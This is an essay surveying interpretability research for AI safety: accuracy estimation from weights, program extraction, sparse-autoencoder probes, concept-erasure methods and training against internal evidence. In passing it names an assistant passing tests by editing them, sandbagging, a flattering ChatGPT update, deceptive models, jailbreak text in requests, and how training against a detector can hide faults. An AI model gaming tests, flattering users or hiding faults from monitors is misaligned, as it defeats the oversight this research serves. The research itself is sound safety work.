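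For now ARC has set an easier target, which is to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights alone as precisely as testing it on 10,000 random sequences would, using the same amount of computation. Such a test would estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, since √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002. ARC would consider this a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described these networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully and proposed the same intermediate target.

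ARC treats explaining such networks as a prerequisite for explaining a language model, because language models can easily do these tasks. But training may have packed the computation in such a small network unusually tightly. A larger network with spare capacity could be easier to interpret, as OpenAI's sparse models were, though it would contain far more to explain.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

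Matching random tests is a worthwhile goal for an estimate based on a network's weights, even though random tests are easy to run. Random tests usually miss very rare failures, while such an estimate could detect the risk without an example of one.

A researcher at ARC describes the plan as using facts about the algorithm a model has learned to work out how often the model would cause a catastrophe. The rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in individual neurons or in the whole model.

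ARC has made progress on networks with random weights, where one of its algorithms estimates an MLP's average output more efficiently than random tests do. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure, which someone has to find and describe for the estimator. The same researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn from a network's finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would not show how the network works. ARC proposes to get around this by watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms. A complete account might then require the network's training history as well as its weights,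 and Sharkey's decompiled network would not include that history.

### Extracting a program

Another approach is to replace the network with an ordinary program and verify the program. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues did this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. Their method converts the network's activations into a limited set of states, finds a formula for moving between the states and writes the result as Python code. It produced a correct program for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 for which GPT-4 failed to write correct code.

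A program extracted from a network can be much easier to verify than the network itself. Suppose a network takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. The extracted program needs two states, "odd" and "even", and a rule that every 1 switches between them. We can verify it by checking four cases, one for each combination of state and next digit. If all four are right, the program is right for strings of any length. Testing the network on every string of length 20 would take more than a million runs, and we still couldn't be certain that it was right for strings of length 21.

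If developers use the program in place of the network, it doesn't matter whether the two work in the same way. Faithfulness does matter if they keep the network, because they have to prove that the network always agrees with the program, and small errors are a problem again.

Both options work only if a short program exists. Gross and colleagues point out that these recurrent networks are much smaller than their own transformers, which are already tiny. For a language model, the program could be as long as the manual that Ryan Greenblatt imagined. Developers might still extract programs for particular components, such as the part of a model that does arithmetic, and verify those.

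*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) treats verification as one part of a three-part design. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Interpretability could help with the proof, but the guarantee also depends on how accurate the world model is and how well the specification captures which effects are acceptable.

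### There is no formula for "harmless"

The specification for finding the largest of four numbers fits on one line, but nobody can write a similar one for "harmless". A developer could prove that a model never outputs any word from a list of dangerous chemicals, but the model would still be dangerous if it could misspell a chemical's name or describe its structure. A complete account of the network wouldn't solve this, because it would describe what the network does without specifying which behaviors are harmful.

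The inputs need a specification too. Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for sequences in which every number is equally likely. They can adapt the bounds to other mixtures of sequences, because their proofs bound groups of inputs separately and add up the results. But there is no formula for the messages people will send to a chatbot. The researcher at ARC suggests learning about these messages from samples, since they, unlike the model's weights, haven't been optimised to look good to the developers. That seems reasonable for ordinary use, but people who attack a model choose their messages to make it fail.

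Developers can avoid part of the problem by verifying a narrower property, such as "this program never sends data to an address outside the approved list." This has a precise meaning, and a proof of it would be valuable even if the program could do harm in other ways. Such properties suit software that acts through a few well-defined channels, but they are less useful for a model that gives advice, where the harm depends on what the words mean and what people do with them.

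For the general problem, the ARC researcher mentions two current ideas. One is to build a system that defers to its users' later decisions, and the other is to let the system estimate what users would want on reflection. He prefers a modest version, in which the system keeps users safe according to their present preferences and leaves hard questions to their future selves. But a system that aims for users' later approval could get it by influencing their judgment instead of doing what is good for them, and a specification would have to distinguish the two. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

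ARC has also considered an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require a definition of harm. If researchers know why a model normally performs well, they might be able to detect inputs on which it appears to perform well for a different reason. For example, an assistant that usually passes software tests by fixing the code would trigger a warning if it passed one by editing the test. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

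## Predicting capabilities, editing models and training on internal evidence

A developer who can't write a formula for "harmless" can still ask narrower questions: whether the model could carry out a cyberattack that no tester has got it to attempt, whether information about a dangerous subject can be deleted from it, and whether the last round of training changed what it was meant to change. Sharkey hoped that a good enough description of the network would help with all three.

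### Abilities nobody has seen

Testers can only report the abilities they draw out of a model, and a better prompt may draw out more. Sharkey argues that examining the model's internals could reveal abilities that testers have missed. If a model has every representation needed for a cyberattack, it may use them in some context that nobody has found yet.

This inference holds only if the labels are right, the features are connected so that each step can use the previous step's result, some realistic input activates them together, and the model gets through the whole sequence without a fatal mistake. A model might have features for every chess piece, for legal moves and for threats, and still play badly because nothing in it combines them over several moves, which a list of features alone would not show.

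Ruling an ability out is harder still, because a feature may be missing from the dictionary and present in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Three of four leading types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of them, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain feature, and she doesn't find it in a dictionary that contains 8% of the true ones. The chance that the model has it falls only to

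(0.5 × 0.92) / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5) ≈ 48%

Dictionaries for real models may do better or worse than this, and nobody can check, since nobody has the list of true features.

The best evidence that models have abilities they don't show comes from a project that Google DeepMind's interpretability team supervised. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which has learned to work through problems at length, with the base model that developers had trained it from. They measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form this is

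D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two models give to token t. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.01, that token alone contributes 0.5 × ln 50 ≈ 2.0. If both models give it 0.5, it contributes nothing.

The models mostly agreed. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. When made to continue from "Wait", the base model backtracked fairly well, so perhaps it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those points, a steering vector made the base model backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

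That supports Sharkey's premise, but it isn't a prediction, because the researchers took the timing from a model that already displayed the ability. In a real test, they would examine only the base model, write down which abilities further training would and wouldn't bring out, and then train it. Published forecasts of this kind are hard to find. The auditors in the sandbagging game had to recognise hidden abilities, but they relied mainly on transcripts.

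A partial description of a model may be enough to justify a warning that it has a certain ability, since testers can then look for a prompt that confirms the ability. Nothing available today comes close to supporting a claim that an ability is absent.

### Finding the concept before changing it

Removing a concept from a model requires locating it first. A dictionary of features should make this easy, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it does. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, including kinds of requests absent from the detector's training data.

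The team compared two detectors. A linear probe multiplies every number in the activations by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. A sparse probe does the same with only a few autoencoder features. The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar requests because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

They trained both on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests included text meant to get past the model's refusals, and this text differed between the training and test sets. The researchers also made harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model only to repeat a dangerous sentence in capitals.

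The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single feature could even fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they did well on new requests of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

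The autoencoder caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the real activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Testing only familiar requests would have made the reconstruction look nearly perfect.

Smith and colleagues are unsure what else went wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have failed to learn it. Accidental patterns can also have features, in which case sparsity wouldn't necessarily stop a probe from using them. The team guesses that several of these explanations are true.

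The features did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this before running the comparison, which helped the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also catch such flaws. Autoencoders sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard probes did not consistently improve results.

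These results count against a particular tool. The activations contained information about harmful intent, and a very simple method, a probe, could extract it. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of.

### Switching features off

The simplest way to edit a model with a dictionary is to find the features for a subject and suppress them whenever they activate. Farrell et al. (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried this with biology questions from a benchmark of potentially dangerous knowledge. According to *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), they picked features that were active often on the texts to forget and rarely on the biology texts to keep.

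Setting these features to zero was ineffective. Setting them to negative values worked better, and doing this to a single feature could remove the answers to some questions with little damage outside biology. But to cover several topics, Farrell et al. had to suppress several features at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), an existing method that needs no dictionary. RMU trains the model so that its activations on the unwanted texts move towards random values while those on other texts stay the same.

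Zeroing a feature would have been enough if it removed the knowledge. It wasn't enough, which suggests that the rest of the activations still carried much of the same information, and that negative values worked by pushing the model away from the subject. This kind of edit also lasts only while the autoencoder is attached, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the autoencoder.

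### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, made the change permanent with a method called PISCES. It relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The strengths a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the input, but the vectors are part of the weights. An autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can therefore split up the vectors themselves.

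To erase Harry Potter, the researchers first look for features that make words such as "Hogwarts" more or less likely, and check the candidates by hand. Then they find the vectors that contain those features. Suppose a Potter feature has strengths of 8, 5 and 1 in three vectors, and the researchers edit any vector with at least half the maximum strength. They replace the 8 and the 5 with a negative value such as −8, and leave the third vector alone. Editing a vector adds a small reconstruction error, so editing all of them would do more harm than good.

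Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models and asked open-ended questions about each concept and about related subjects. They also tested whether the knowledge came back. For this they trained the edited model on texts about the concept, after removing any text that contained the answers. A model that had really lost the facts shouldn't be able to recover them from such texts. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's:

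| Model and method | Erased concept | Related subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |

Before retraining, PISCES and RMU look almost identical on Llama. Afterwards, RMU's model has nearly all of its knowledge back and PISCES's has about two-thirds. A developer who only questioned the models before retraining would therefore have learned very little about what had been removed. The last column is not enough to judge a method by. MEMIT, a method designed to edit individual facts, resists retraining on Gemma as well as PISCES does, but it badly damaged much of the model's other knowledge.

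PISCES works only for concepts that the autoencoder has captured. It did best on subjects with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which is more relevant to safety.

### A route that the edits had missed

Some of the same researchers later found that the knowledge had survived in the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) points out that most erasure methods change only the MLPs. The embedding for "Hogwarts" already contains a good deal of information about Harry Potter.

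Their method, EMBER, writes each embedding as a sum of directions shared with a small number of other tokens, plus an error. A language model checks which directions belong to the concept, and EMBER subtracts them:

e′ = e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

Here e is the embedding, z₁ and z₂ are directions for the unwanted concept, y₁ and y₂ are their strengths in this token, and δ sets how much to remove. Values of δ above 1 often worked best, even though they subtract more of the concept than the method found in the token.

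EMBER changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept. Suslik and colleagues combined it with older methods and tested 18 concepts using multiple-choice questions with four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Method | Erased concept | Erased concept after retraining | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | – | 92.4 |
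| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 78.0 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 81.6 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 76.6 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 79.2 |
| Matrix factorisation of the MLPs, with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 76.4 |

The last method resists retraining best. After retraining, the model scores 10 percentage points above chance, about 17% of the original 59, compared with 76% for RMU alone. But the method lowered the model's score on related subjects by 16 points, and Gemma still scored 37.7% on the erased concepts after erasure, before any retraining.

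PISCES is missing from the table because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions. Suslik and colleagues explain that it mainly suppresses what a model writes in open-ended answers. A model can lose the ability to produce an answer and still pick it from a list.

EMBER mostly damaged concepts close to the one it erased. After it erased Harry Potter, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry. After it erased Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally, but defined "romance" as a musical style and got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. The method works only on English words, so the same concept may remain accessible in other languages.

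These edits removed much of the targeted knowledge without a complete account of the network. But there is no complete list of where that knowledge is stored, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that attention heads may hold some of it too. The edits also targeted concepts with fairly clear boundaries, which a dangerous ability may lack, since breaking into computers takes much the same knowledge as defending them.

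Keeping only approved abilities avoids having to search for hidden routes, but it requires a description of the model good enough to run on its own. Existing decompositions still lose too much of the model's performance for that.

### Comparing what training changed

Two alignment methods can produce models that behave equally well in every test. Sharkey suggested comparing what each method does inside the model, which might also reveal gaps in the training data. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) gives a case where this could have helped. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Expert testers had reported beforehand that the model felt "off", but OpenAI had no good way to turn that impression into a specific finding. Comparing the old and new models' internals might have done so. However, Goodfire has a commercial interest in this kind of work, and the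 benefit it describes is hypothetical.

Researchers have also compared models in practice. For example, Anthropic compared two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a base model with a reasoning model. Neither comparison required a full description of the models.

Ranking two alignment methods also requires a measurement that works equally well on both models. Smith and colleagues got noticeably better single-feature probes for the same Gemma model just by training its autoencoder on conversations. If an autoencoder's dictionary fit one model better than the other, a feature could appear weaker in the second model even if both had learned the same thing.

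### Watching a model learn

A developer could also examine a model repeatedly during training to try to notice a dangerous ability before it shows in the model's behaviour. The small network that learned clock arithmetic is an encouraging case. It first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly. Neel Nanda and his co-authors showed in 2023 that the wave-based method had been forming gradually before that jump. But they knew what to measure because they had already worked out how the finished network operated, and nobody will have a finished version of a new frontier model to study in advance.

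The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one dictionary for the larger Gemma model takes 3,844 processor-hours. At that rate, making a new dictionary for each of 100 snapshots would take 16 days on 1,000 processors, and the models that worry people are far larger. Updating the existing descriptions, as Sharkey proposed, might take less computation. Following a few features or a probe might be enough for an expected danger, but noticing an unexpected one would take something much closer to a full description at every snapshot.

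### Penalising what the method finds

The most ambitious use is to train on the internal evidence, penalizing the model for features its developers don't want. It is also the most demanding, because the network may learn to represent the same thing in a form the method cannot detect.

Training models against a detector changes what a clean result means. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a fault and a detector catches 80 of them without false alarms. Discarding those 80 leaves 920 models, of which 20, or about 2%, are faulty. But if developers instead train all 1,000 models until the detector finds nothing, the 80% detection rate no longer applies, because it was measured on models that hadn't been trained against the detector. Anywhere from zero to 10% of the models could still be faulty, and developers can't use the detector to find out how many.

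The CRISP results in the table above show that suppressed features can be a poor guide to what knowledge remains in a model. CRISP identifies autoencoder features that are active on the unwanted concept and trains the model to suppress them, so it is a modest example of training against internal evidence. Accuracy on Llama fell from 84% to 37%, and retraining brought it back to 76%. When the embeddings were edited too, accuracy after retraining reached only 52%. Some of the knowledge had therefore probably been in the embeddings all along, so the recovery doesn't show that the knowledge moved during training.

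Goodfire is optimistic about using interpretability in training. It wants developers to shape a model's internal mechanisms deliberately instead of choosing data and hoping the model learns what they intended. Sharkey was more cautious. He called it an open question whether future methods would be robust enough, but thought researchers could probably answer it by experiment before anyone relied on such training for highly capable and possibly deceptive models.

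The main argument against training on internal evidence is that it would compromise a test developers could otherwise use on the finished model. An interpretability method that played no part in training gives independent evidence about that model, which matters most if the model might be deceptive. Hubinger's hardest level of transparency, training deception away without merely hiding it, is possible only if this problem has been solved.

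Some methods use internal evidence without rewarding the model for a clean reading. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, in another project that Google DeepMind's team supervised, wanted to stop a model from learning something that was present in all of its training data. Their method, CAFT, removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. For one direction v of length 1, the activations h become

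h′ = h − (h · v)v

so if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the model has only (0, 4) to work with. It can't learn to rely on v, because v is always empty. The researchers used this to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely, and they didn't have to change the data.

CAFT requires only the directions for the unwanted concept, not an account of the whole model. But if the model also represents the concept along directions nobody has found, it can still learn from those. A developer would have to look for the concept afterwards with a different method that can find what the first one missed.
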